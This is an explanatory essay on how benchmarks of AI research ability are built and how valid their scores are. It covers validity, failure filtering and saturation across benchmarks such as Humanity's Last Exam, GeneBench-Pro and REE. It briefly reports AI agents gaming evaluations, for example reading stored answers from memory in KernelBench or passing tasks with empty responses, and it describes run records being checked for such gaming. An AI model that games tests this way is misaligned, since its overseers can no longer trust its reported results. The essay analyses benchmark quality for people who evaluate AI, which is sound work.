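# Quality standards for benchmarks of AI research ability

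## What does it mean to measure research ability?

A benchmark of research ability tests how well AI systems can do science. It consists of a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, and usually produces one number, such as the percentage of tasks a system completed. Developers quote these numbers when they release a model, and outsiders use them to anticipate future developments. One reason for the interest, according to *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is that a thorough set of benchmarks on AI research and development would give an early sign that AI systems were starting to automate the work of improving AI.

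Research ability is the ability to choose questions, design and carry out studies, interpret the results and report them correctly. Nobody can observe it directly, so benchmark builders infer it from the answers, programs and papers that an AI system produces. Most of the difficulty in measuring research ability comes from this inference, and the field has a few terms for describing it.

### The basic terms

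A driving test illustrates most of the vocabulary. The whole test, including its list of manoeuvres and its marking sheet, is like the benchmark. Reversing into a parking bay is one task, meaning a unit that gets its own mark. In AI benchmarks, a task can be anything from a one-line question to a project that takes many hours.

An AI agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a code runner or web search. It has to look, act, see what happened and correct, like a candidate in a road test rather than a written theory test. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The same model can do better in a better harness, just as the same driver parks better with a reversing camera, so an agent's score always reflects both the model and the harness.

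Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement would give the same result. A driving test is reliable if another examiner on another day would pass the same candidates. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability that the test's builders had in mind. Psychologists use "construct" to mean a quality that nobody can observe directly. A driving test has construct validity to the extent that people who pass can also drive at night, in rain and in unfamiliar towns. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Steed and Bergman describe a common mismatch in AI testing, in which people make claims about a system's mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured how accurately it answers maths problems.

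### A steady score can still be wrong

Suppose that every learner driver in a town practises the one route that the local examiners use. They pass on Monday and would pass again on Friday with a different examiner, so the test is very reliable, but passing it is poor evidence that they can drive anywhere else.

AI benchmarks have produced similar cases. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes models that reached top scores on sets of questions about chest X-rays without receiving any X-ray. Exactly how they did this is unknown, but the wording of the questions very likely revealed the answers. The models would presumably score just as well if tested again next week, but their scores would still not show whether they can read an X-ray.

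*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) provides a case closer to research. It tested agents that analyse scientific data by withdrawing the evidence on which the correct answer depended, or reversing it so that it pointed the other way. The agents often noticed the change but kept their original answer. They still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit after the evidence was withdrawn, so most of the score cannot be a measure of how well they use evidence. They may have remembered published findings or guessed well from the task description. The paper proposes a stricter measure, "evidence-grounded accuracy", which combines correctness with how the agent responds when the evidence is withdrawn or reversed.

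A test can also target the right ability but give unsteady results. Suppose an examiner takes each candidate on one long, unplanned drive through real traffic. This tests driving ability, but a burst of rain or a careless cyclist can decide the result. Classical test theory separates the two problems. In it, a score is X = T + E, where T is the average a candidate would get over endless repetitions and E is chance error. Reliability is the share of the variation between candidates' scores that comes from T, or Var(T)/Var(X). The correlation between X and anything outside the test, such as later accidents, cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.49, that correlation can be at most 0.7, however well the drive is chosen.

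Averaging five independent drives raises reliability from 0.49 to about 0.83 and the ceiling to about 0.91. It doesn't help in the town where everyone has memorised the route, because T there is itself an average of scores that measure the wrong thing. So paying for more runs can fix a benchmark that measures the right ability but gives noisy results, while a benchmark that measures the wrong thing needs different tasks.

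Chance error is a practical problem with agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which the same agent often got different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. The Princeton researchers also call this a lack of reliability, but they mean the agent's consistency rather than the measurement's. An agent that solves a task in 70% of its attempts is unreliable in this sense, but a benchmark can still measure it reliably by giving it enough attempts that the result is about 70% every time.

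### Which parts of research have answers to check

A study of why some patients do not respond to a drug might begin with somebody suspecting that a certain gene variant matters and judging that the suspicion is worth two years of work. The team then decides which patients to compare, how many, and what to measure. They carry out the study, analyse the data and write a report. To grade an AI system on all this, a benchmark builder needs something to grade each part against, and what is available differs greatly from part to part.

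Carrying out experiments and analysing data are the stages of research with the most checkable answers. Code either passes its tests or fails them. A given statistical model fitted to a given dataset has one correct result, and benchmark builders who generate artificial data know which effect they put in it. Interpretation is harder to check, since the data may show that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other. A grader can check a study design for certain faults, such as a missing comparison group, but no answer key lists every good design. In a report, a grader can compare every number with the logs and confirm that the experiments took place, but has to judge whether the conclusion is stated with the right degree of confidence. The choice of research question has no answer key at the time of the test, because a question's worth becomes clear years later, if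 at all.

*InquiTree* (2026) sorts existing benchmarks by the part of research they cover. IdeaBench and Idea2Plan collect proposals and experimental plans that nobody carries out. ScienceAgentBench and SciCode run and check the code a system writes, but the task supplies the scientific goal, so the agent works as a technician. MLGym and MLE-bench let an agent edit and rerun experiments over a long period, but only in machine learning, and they mostly score how much it improves a single metric. DiscoveryWorld covers the whole cycle of discovery, but in a simulated laboratory with simplified physics.

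Benchmarks mostly measure the parts of research that can be easily checked. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that most benchmarks reward finishing a task or answering a single question correctly, and that only a minority test whether the work is sound or reproducible. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also finds that benchmarks for scientific agents mainly score outcomes. Automated grading is one reason. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that deciding to automate grading creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can readily score.

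*SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 108 expert-made cases of turning scientific data into images. Its builders state that they exclude open-ended exploration, and cases with several valid results, so that a grader can verify outcomes repeatedly. That choice seems reasonable, but it means that a high score is evidence of skill at well-specified visualisation work and only weak evidence of skill at the exploring that scientists do before they know what they want to see.

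### Questions and projects

Tests of research ability come in two main kinds. One consists of hard questions with one right answer, such as a physics problem with a numerical solution, or a multiple-choice question that only a specialist could be expected to get right. Grading takes little time or money, so a benchmark can include hundreds or thousands of these questions. They also test knowledge and reasoning separately from the practical complications of laboratory work. But the question's author has already chosen the problem, made it well posed and made sure that an answer exists, which is a large share of the work in research.

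The other kind gives an agent a project, with data, tools and a goal. In *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a project starts from a published paper that is hidden from the agent. Experts break the paper's expected results down into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the agent's output is scored on each one. This covers much more of the research process than a question does, but the score mainly measures how well the agent rediscovers one paper's findings.

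*Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that project benchmarks grade against an anchor, such as a published result or a reference solution, which exists because a human has already done the work. Without an anchor, the agent can do something new, but there is no firm standard for grading it. In MLR-Bench, for example, agents propose their own idea and submit a full paper, which language models then review for clarity, novelty and soundness. A paper can seem sound even if the agent never ran the experiments as described. And when the agent picks its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea or from poor execution, and the score does not separate them. So builders have to choose between measuring how well an agent retraces known work and relying on a reviewer's impression of unknown work. I have not seen a benchmark that avoids this choice entirely, and it may be unavoidable.

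Epoch AI names cost and realism as the two notable obstacles for benchmarks of AI research, because work at a realistic scale needs large numbers of processors and the most consequential research happens inside companies that outsiders cannot see into. Even similar benchmarks can disagree. CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench use similar methods to test whether agents can replicate published results, yet they have given contradictory pictures of performance. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* concludes that at least one of them does not measure this ability well.

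### Task validity and outcome validity

An agent's score is evidence of its ability only if two conditions hold. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) calls them task validity and outcome validity. Task validity holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity holds when a passing grade means that the agent solved the task. Separating the two helps locate the problem when a score misleads.

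The "if and only if" matters because tasks can fail in two ways. A shortcut lets an agent without the ability succeed, as with the missing X-rays, and a broken tool or an impossible instruction makes an agent with the ability fail. Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. An agent that did nothing and returned an empty response passed those tasks. It succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, beating an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

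KernelBench, which tests whether models can write code for graphics processors, had flaws in both task validity and outcome validity. It left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Its test inputs were also too narrow to expose faulty code, which raised the measured success rate by 31 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws of task validity in seven, flaws of outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in how all ten reported results. Few of these are strictly research benchmarks, but there is little reason to expect research benchmarks to have fewer flaws, since research projects are longer and their products are harder to check.

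### What 445 benchmarks look like on inspection

The broadest evidence on construct validity comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers decided which to include and answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors claimed.

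Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so roughly 41% of all the articles had a definition that most people in the field would accept. In 61.2% of the articles, the ability being measured was made up of several sub-abilities. Research ability has many parts and no agreed definition, so it is a hard case on both counts.

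Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking tasks from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. (The paper's later recommendations give 27.0% as the total, so one of the two statements must be wrong.) Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of most of the articles could not tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

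These percentages are somewhat uncertain, though a change of a few points would not alter the general picture. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its coverage ends before PaperBench and MLGym, two benchmarks of AI research from 2025.

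Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations for anyone who builds a benchmark:

1. Define the phenomenon, including what the benchmark leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, and control for side skills such as following a strict answer format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of possible tasks.
4. Where tasks come from older datasets, state the limits that come with them.
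5. Prepare for contamination, the leaking of test material into training data.
6. Compare models with statistical methods, and report the uncertainty.
7. Study the errors to see whether they reflect the ability or something else.
8. Justify the claim to construct validity, with the reasoning from definition to score.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and find it generally valid as a measure of school maths, but they doubt that the result supports claims about logical reasoning in general. The strength of a score as evidence therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) builds a framework on this point. An evaluator first decides whether the claim is about something observable or an abstract construct, then states the claim explicitly, and finally checks whether the evidence supports it.

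An earlier audit, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), covered a wider range of qualities. It scored 24 benchmarks on 46 good practices, drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 people who make or use benchmarks. Each practice received 0, 5, 10 or 15 points. The practices cover a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. Quality varied widely, and most of the benchmarks neither reported the statistical significance of their results nor made them easy to replicate. Many of the practices, such as providing a clear licence or naming a contact person, make a benchmark easier to inspect and use, but a benchmark could satisfy all of these and still have tasks that fail to measure the ability they are meant to test.

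### Official guidance in 2026

Keller and colleagues note that few guidelines exist for constructing rigorous benchmarks, and official bodies have been writing some in 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft released for public comment on 30 January. The draft covers three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announces a companion report on statistical validity. In August, NIST released a further draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method for organisations designing their own assessments.

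The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest to addressing construct validity. It recommends that evaluators fix the "measurement construct" in advance, define it in operational terms and acknowledge what they exclude. Several items match the checklist of Bean and colleagues almost word for word, so the academic work has reached official practice quickly. However, the guidance covers how to use existing evaluations, not how to build new ones, and it largely leaves evaluations of agents to other documents, including NIST's draft and the checklist of Zhu and colleagues.

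*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies that checklist to a research benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results in science. For task validity, the developers rebuilt each published baseline, had a human verify it, and kept the final test data from the agent. For outcome validity, a separate agent computes every score with standard code, and another inspects the record of each run for attempts to game the evaluation. The developers checked the inspecting agent's findings against human judgement. They say the main gap is the lack of a human baseline, so readers cannot yet use the scores to compare an agent with a researcher who has the same task.

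## How are the current hard benchmarks built?

Benchmark developers have to write each task or extract it from existing research, check that it is hard and that its answer is right, and decide how to score attempts. Six prominent benchmarks handle these steps differently. Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and GeneBench-Pro mostly consist of questions with one accepted answer, although a GeneBench-Pro question can take an expert several days. RE-Bench, REE and FIRE-Bench give an agent a research project.

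### Exam questions from specialists

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from about 100 fields, and mathematics has the largest share. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the company Scale AI first presented it in January 2025. About 1,000 experts from 50 countries wrote the questions, according to *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제* (전, 2026), a report on the South Korean news site dongA.com. One question requires translating part of a Roman tombstone inscription, and another is about hummingbird bones.

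*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses original questions whose solutions are known and unambiguous but can't be found with a quick web search. The organisers test each question on leading language models and reject it if the models get it right. Several reviewers with graduate-level training comment on the remaining questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers then decide which ones to approve. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report faults. They also keep a set of questions private, which helps them detect a model that does well only on the published ones.

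Every question is either multiple-choice or has a short exact answer, so a computer can grade it. That rules out work such as a historian's argument about why an empire collapsed, which may take more expertise than answering a question about bird anatomy.

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, covers only mathematics. Professional mathematicians write new, unpublished problems for it, and other mathematicians review them. Each answer is a definite object, such as a very large whole number, that a program can compare with the stored solution. The writers choose answers that nobody could plausibly guess. The problems come in four tiers of difficulty, and the hardest, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. Although mathematicians mostly produce proofs, the program checks only the final answer, so a system that finds the right answer by spotting a pattern gets the same credit as one that could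 prove the result.

A companion set contains 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of unsolved questions. Because the problems are unsolved, the set has no answer key, and nobody needs to test them on models to know that they are hard. But grading them takes much more work, since somebody must check the proof before a solution counts.

### Simulated data with a recoverable answer

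Data analysis is difficult to turn into exam questions because two competent analysts can make different choices and both be right. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) argues that this undermines many biology benchmarks based on real datasets. Suppose an analysis has six steps, and at each step there is a 10% chance that a sound choice differs from the benchmark author's. An analyst who never makes a mistake would match the author at every step only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), or 25% of the time with 13 steps. The benchmark would look very hard, and harder still with longer tasks, because of these differences in choice rather than any lack of skill.

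GeneBench-Pro, which OpenAI released in June 2026, avoids this by simulating its data. It has 129 problems in genetics and related parts of biology and medicine. The developers start with a type of analysis that scientists often do, avoiding textbook examples that a model may have memorised. They choose an estimand, the quantity the agent has to estimate, and write a program that generates messy data around it. The answer key is the estimate that a correct analysis would get from those data, not the value the developers fed into the simulation, because random variation can make that value impossible to recover.

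The developers then run plausible but wrong analyses and check that each gives a clearly different answer. They also check that small, reasonable differences, such as a slightly stricter quality cutoff, don't change the grade. Leading AI models attempt the draft over several rounds, and the developers read the records to look for leaked answers, unintended shortcuts and prompts that don't match the grader.

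One of the problems concerns screening for DRX1, an invented disease gene. A child can have the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy. The agent receives five tables: screened adults, possible partners, control samples, a description of what the test looks for, and the raw measurements. It has to estimate the probability that a person who tests negative is still a carrier, and then a couple's risk of having an affected child. The second number is the first multiplied by the share of carriers among partners and by 1/4, so an early mistake carries through to the final answer. Some signals in the data resemble a missing piece of the gene but come from elsewhere in the genome. Only some partners have test results, and an agent that averages over those alone will get the wrong share of carriers.

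The prompt falsely states that the data come from a real experiment and that the quality of the agent's reasoning will count. The data are simulated, and the grader ignores the written reasoning. A run passes only if every requested number falls within a set tolerance. Li and Ho defend this all-or-nothing rule by arguing that an analysis with the wrong final answer is of no use to whoever has to act on it. They acknowledge the drawback that a run that goes wrong at the last step scores the same as one that fails immediately.

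The benchmark grew out of an earlier version with 103 problems. The developers withdrew three, substantially redesigned and hardened 54, and added 29 new ones. Eleven outside experts, from graduate students to professors, reviewed 84 candidates, of which 82 made the final set. The other 47 problems had no outside review, which matters because the reviewers found serious faults. One found that the reference solution for a well-known genetic method didn't implement that method. Another traced an implausibly low correlation between simulated parents and children to a faulty formula.

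Ten of the problems are public. The developers gave 50 others to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, and kept the remaining 69 private. Each model made five or ten attempts at every problem, and its score is the average pass rate. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest in OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), with 28.7%, or 31.5% in its more expensive Pro mode. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model from another company, scored 16.0%.

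### Projects that start from a working solution

RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR released in 2024, was an early attempt to compare agents with people on research projects. It has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster. The agent gets a working solution and up to eight hours to improve it. RE-Bench scores the result on a continuous scale, where the starting solution counts as 0 and a strong reference solution by METR's staff counts as 1.

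METR also had 61 experts do the tasks, in 71 attempts of eight hours each, with the same starting solutions and scoring as the agents. The best agents were ahead after two hours. According to Codesota's *Agentic AI*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, the agents of late 2024 levelled off at about that point while the experts kept improving. By the eighth hour the experts had narrowly overtaken them. Those agents are long out of date, but which side wins can still depend on the time limit, so a comparison with people has to state it.

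*REE* (Xuan, 2026), short for Research Entrance Exam, applies a similar format to science in general. It has 100 problems in five broad areas and 23 narrower domains. The problems come from active research, and domain experts reviewed every one. An agent has up to 12 hours to improve a working starter solution. The benchmark then puts the agent's result on a common scale with an established expert solution, evaluated under comparable conditions.

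Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. On average, both were ahead within the first two hours. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 won on 67 problems and Grok 4.7 on 61. The agents could use development data while they worked, but their final score came from separate, hidden test cases.

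These results are impressive, but "beating the expert solution" is easy to misread. RE-Bench's experts worked on the same task with the same time limit. REE's comparison is with an existing method, which its developers may never have tuned for this problem. An expert given 12 hours and the same starter solution might also beat that method, perhaps often. Without human scores under those conditions, we can't tell from the 86% whether Claude Opus 5.5 is better at this work than an expert.

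A win by any margin also counts. Claude Opus 5.5 led by more than five points on 72 problems, so 14 of its 86 wins were by five points or less. As EconoTimes points out, each system had only one run per problem, so some of those narrow wins might become losses in a repeat test.

### Rediscovering a published finding

An agent that improves a program gets a score at each step and can use it to check whether the last change helped. Much empirical research offers no such signal, because the aim is to find out what is true. FIRE-Bench, from February 2026, tests this kind of research by asking agents to rediscover published findings.

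Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took the core tasks in *FIRE-Bench* from papers about how language models behave. They searched the 2024 and 2025 proceedings of three leading machine-learning conferences by keyword, and used a language model to narrow the results to about 50 papers that mainly analyse such behaviour. Two of the researchers read these and kept 30. Each paper had to use only public data and models, report specific findings that a grader could check, and have main experiments that could run within 24 hours on modest hardware. The team added ten papers from other parts of machine learning, for a total of 40 fully tested tasks, and released 60 more papers for others to use.

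To turn a paper into a task, a language model first breaks it down into a tree, with the broad research question at the top, narrower questions below it, and individual experiments at the bottom. The builders pick an experiment that led to one of the paper's main figures or tables and give the agent the question one level above it. In one task, the agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long text. The task specifies which data to use and how to measure success, but the agent has to design the experiment itself. The original paper found that models did best when the information was at the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle.

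The agent writes up its conclusion, and a language model splits both this text and the paper's own account of the result into single claims. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The score, called F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent makes five claims, and three of them match three of the paper's four claims, its precision is 0.60 (three of five) and its recall is 0.75 (three of four). Its F1 is then 0.67, or 67 on the benchmark's scale. Wang and colleagues compared the automated grading with human judgement on a third of the reference cases and got an F1 of 0.89.

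A true claim that the original paper doesn't contain lowers the agent's score. An agent that designs a different but valid experiment and learns something else can therefore lose points. Wang and colleagues track such cases separately and say they are rare.

No agent reached 50, and results varied a lot from run to run. Most failures came from poor planning or conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and fewer came from programming. The agents used models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced, so these results are weak evidence of what an agent could do at the end of 2026.

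### Filtering by failure

Humanity's Last Exam kept a question only if current models failed it. This practice, filtering by failure, saves reviewers from spending time on questions that would not distinguish between models. But it also guarantees low scores at launch, so we learn little about the models from them.

The filter also keeps some tasks the model can solve, because a model that fails a task once may solve it the next time. Suppose a builder has 200 candidate tasks. A model has no chance of solving 100 of them and a 40% chance of solving each of the other 100. The builder runs the model once and keeps the tasks it fails. All 100 impossible tasks stay, along with about 60 of the others. The model's score on these 160 tasks is 0% by construction. If the same model tries them again, it should solve about 40% of the 60, or 24 tasks, which raises its score to 15% without any change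 in the model.

More generally, let p be the model's chance of solving a task, with mean μ and variance σ² across the candidates. After a filter of one failed attempt, the expected score on a second attempt is

μ − σ²/(1 − μ).

In the example, μ is 0.2 and σ² is 0.04, which gives 0.15. If the model instead has the same 20% chance on every task, the variance is zero and it will score 20% on the second attempt, as it would have without the filter. A single failure separates hard tasks from easy ones only to the extent that the tasks differ in difficulty.

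Requiring more failures helps quickly. For the same 200 candidates:

| Failed attempts required | Same model's expected score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 10.6% |
| 3 | 7.1% |
| 5 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.2% |

So when a model "improves" from 0% to 15% soon after a benchmark's release, the builders should first rerun the old model.

*Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated worlds for testing agents on scientific discovery, filters tasks more carefully. Its builders make tasks at different levels of difficulty and run a pilot model on eight examples of each level, or 16 when the result is close to the limit. A level counts as hard enough if the model solves at most 40% of the examples, and the builders reject it if the model solves more than 60%. They also give the same examples to a program scripted with a method for solving them, which helps to show that the tasks are possible.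 They keep these examples out of the final test, so that they select a type of task rather than individual examples the model failed through bad luck.

Eight attempts is still a small sample. A level that the model would solve 60% of the time in the long run has a 17% chance of looking hard enough because the model solves it in three or fewer of eight attempts. With 16 attempts, the chance falls to about 6%.

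Filtering out the tasks that a model can solve is also unfair to that model. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, can each solve 50 of 100 tasks, but only 25 of those are tasks that both can solve. If a builder uses A as the filter and keeps the 50 tasks it failed, A will score 0% on the final benchmark, while B will score 50% because it can solve 25 of them. Anyone who looks only at the scores will conclude that B is far better. Using several models from different companies as filters spreads this disadvantage among them, but a model that wasn't used as a filter still benefits.

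OpenAI suspected a bias of this kind in GeneBench-Pro, because the benchmark's developers had used GPT models to test and harden the problems. It found that competitors' models at best matched the GPT model of the same period, and usually did considerably worse. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias. If GPT models were well ahead, a filter that targeted their weaknesses could have narrowed their lead without eliminating it. The development process may also have favoured GPT models, because developers who repair a prompt after seeing how GPT models misread it will end up with prompts that suit those models. To find out whether the process biased the results, somebody would have to harden the same draft problems with another company's model and see whether the ranking changes.

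Filtering for questions that models fail also selects for broken questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, but it keeps all 50 broken ones (unless a model makes the same mistake as the author), so the share of broken questions rises from 5% to 21%. The reviewers who check the remaining questions therefore have a much harder job than the quality of the submissions would suggest.

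The filter can even make models look more overconfident than they are. Phan and colleagues report that models gave wrong answers to Humanity's Last Exam with high confidence, and that their calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was above 70%. But a model that is right on 80% of the questions where it claims to be 80% sure is perfectly calibrated, and it will still look badly overconfident if a builder keeps only the questions it got wrong. Some of the measured overconfidence is probably real, since models do state false things with confidence, but the exam is a poor way to measure how much.

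A builder can avoid these problems by choosing tasks without looking at how models perform. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) set five criteria for its twelve problems before anyone wrote a solution. A problem had to be in scope, have a known solution, need several non-trivial steps of reasoning, allow a clear mathematical score, and use a type of score that no other problem used. The builders made one change after seeing results, splitting a neuroscience task into three because success at one part could hide failure at another. Some tasks chosen this way may turn out to be too easy to be informative, which wastes some effort, but the scores don't depend on which model the builders happened to try first.

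### Saturation

Hard benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older and easier exam that also covers many subjects. 전 reported that in January 2026, a year after the release of Humanity's Last Exam, the best score on it was still only 38.3%, by Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 29.9%. Newer models have since replaced both.

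FrontierMath's Tier 4 shows how quickly models can saturate a hard benchmark. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported this in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

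The two percentages come from different versions of the test, so the corrections could account for part of the rise, but not a large part. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the corrections dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a strong enough model could have scored 58%, and the models of July 2025 scored far below that.

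Scores on GeneBench-Pro are rising too. GPT-5 solved under 5% of the problems when work began on the original version. On the current version, GPT-5.2 scores 4.9%, GPT-5.5 12.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 28.7%. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that at this pace the benchmark might be saturated by the end of the year.

The average hides large differences between problems, though. GPT-5.2 failed every attempt on 77.5% of the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on 45.7% and solved 30.2% at least half the time, with most of its score coming from problems it solves fairly often. How fast the average rises from here depends on the problems it never solved. Models may solve them soon if they require the same skills in longer chains. But if some have faulty answer keys, correct answers to those will still be marked wrong, and scores will level off below 100%.

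REE was already close to this point when it came out, at least if the score is the share of problems on which an agent beats the expert. An agent that wins on 86% of problems can improve by only 14 percentage points. The underlying scale may have more room, since an agent can beat the expert by a small or large margin. Continuous scores show that margin, unlike win counts, which is a good reason for reports on REE to include it.

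Builders usually respond to saturation by adding harder tasks. In *Openhagen Worlds*, a stronger model solved most single questions and short projects, so the builders tried projects with 12 to 20 stages, which the model mostly failed. In all 32 failures they recorded on these long projects, the agent used up its whole budget. In 29 of them it wrote fewer notes than its notebook could hold, and in the other three it filled the notebook only after it had lost access to the readings it needed. The builders conclude that memory and planning are the remaining obstacles. This means that the harder tasks test something different from the easier ones. If scores fall when longer projects are added, the drop may reflect poor note-taking more than poor reasoning about evidence.

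### Is a task that defeats models close to research?

Tasks can be hard for many reasons. A question about hummingbird bones is hard because few people know the answer, a Tier 4 problem because it needs advanced mathematics, and a 20-stage project because the agent runs out of memory. Scientists face all of these difficulties at times, but none is specific to research, and a task can be too hard for every model without involving anything a scientist would recognise as a discovery. Conversely, a normal part of research, such as suggesting a sensible follow-up to a failed experiment, may be easy for models.

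The people who build these benchmarks mostly make limited claims about them. Phan and colleagues say that high performance on Humanity's Last Exam would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions. That is a narrower ability than research requires or the exam's name implies.

OpenAI says that GeneBench-Pro measures "research taste", which it defines as the chain of judgement calls that shape an analysis, including which questions the data can support. The problems test several of these calls. An agent has to notice that something is wrong with the data and change its method accordingly. Li and Ho found that models often notice the problem but don't change their method. In one problem, both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol identified that the timing of a drug treatment mattered. GPT-5.5 still used a conventional survival model, which ignores how a patient's condition affects when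 treatment starts. GPT-5.6 Sol switched to a method that corrects for this.

But the prompt tells the agent which quantity to estimate, and the developers made sure the data support exactly one answer. A scientist with a new dataset has no such guarantee, and often the right conclusion is that the data can't answer the question. Li and Ho partly concede this, writing that the benchmark doesn't try to reproduce the missing documentation, scale or irregularities of real studies. They also estimate that a typical problem would take an expert 10 to 40 hours, while OpenAI gives 20 to 40 hours based on a survey of the reviewers. No expert seems to have been timed, so these figures are rough impressions of difficulty rather than a human baseline.

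FIRE-Bench comes closer to the full process, because the agent designs the experiment and decides what it shows. Wang and colleagues call this "constrained rediscovery". But the agent can assume a clear finding exists, since the builders admitted only papers that had one. Real projects often end with no finding, and a good researcher has to recognise when that has happened, which a benchmark made only from successful papers can't test.

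The agents won on REE, and Xuan reports that their best solutions mostly adapted or combined methods already established in the field. This may be the benchmark's most informative result. Much useful science is done this way, and an agent that can do it in two hours across 23 domains would save researchers a great deal of time. But REE includes only work that a program can score. EconoTimes notes that it leaves out research that needs physical experiments, new data or human judgement of the results.

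Agents have done much worse where nobody prepared a scoring program in advance. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which a Princeton-based team gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and six days to work on them. The papers' authors rejected both results. *Into the Unknown* asks agents for follow-up papers on open scientific problems, and none of 135 submissions met all the conditions the scientists had set. These tests used different models and judges from REE, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain the gap between winning 86 of 100 contests and satisfying the scientists in none of 135 cases, and much of it probably comes from the work REE's builders did before the agents started.

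## How broad must the coverage be?

REE's 100 problems come from 23 scientific domains, but an agent does the same kind of work in all of them, which is improving a program. LifeSciBench, which OpenAI released in June 2026, covers only the life sciences, but its tasks are as different as planning a DNA construct and criticising somebody else's study. Which benchmark is broader depends on how one divides up research. A benchmark's taxonomy is the list of areas it claims to cover. An area can be a scientific field, such as genetics, or a stage of research, such as designing an experiment.

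To make a taxonomy, a builder decides what field the benchmark should represent, divides that field into areas, and assigns each task to one or more of them. Readers need to know where the areas came from, which parts of the field have no tasks, and how many tasks each area contains. The definitions also have to be clear enough that two people would put the same task in the same area. Humanity's Last Exam let contributors declare a subject for their own questions and ended up with more than a hundred. These include artificial intelligence, machine learning, data science and statistics, so a question about training a neural network could be in any of the four.

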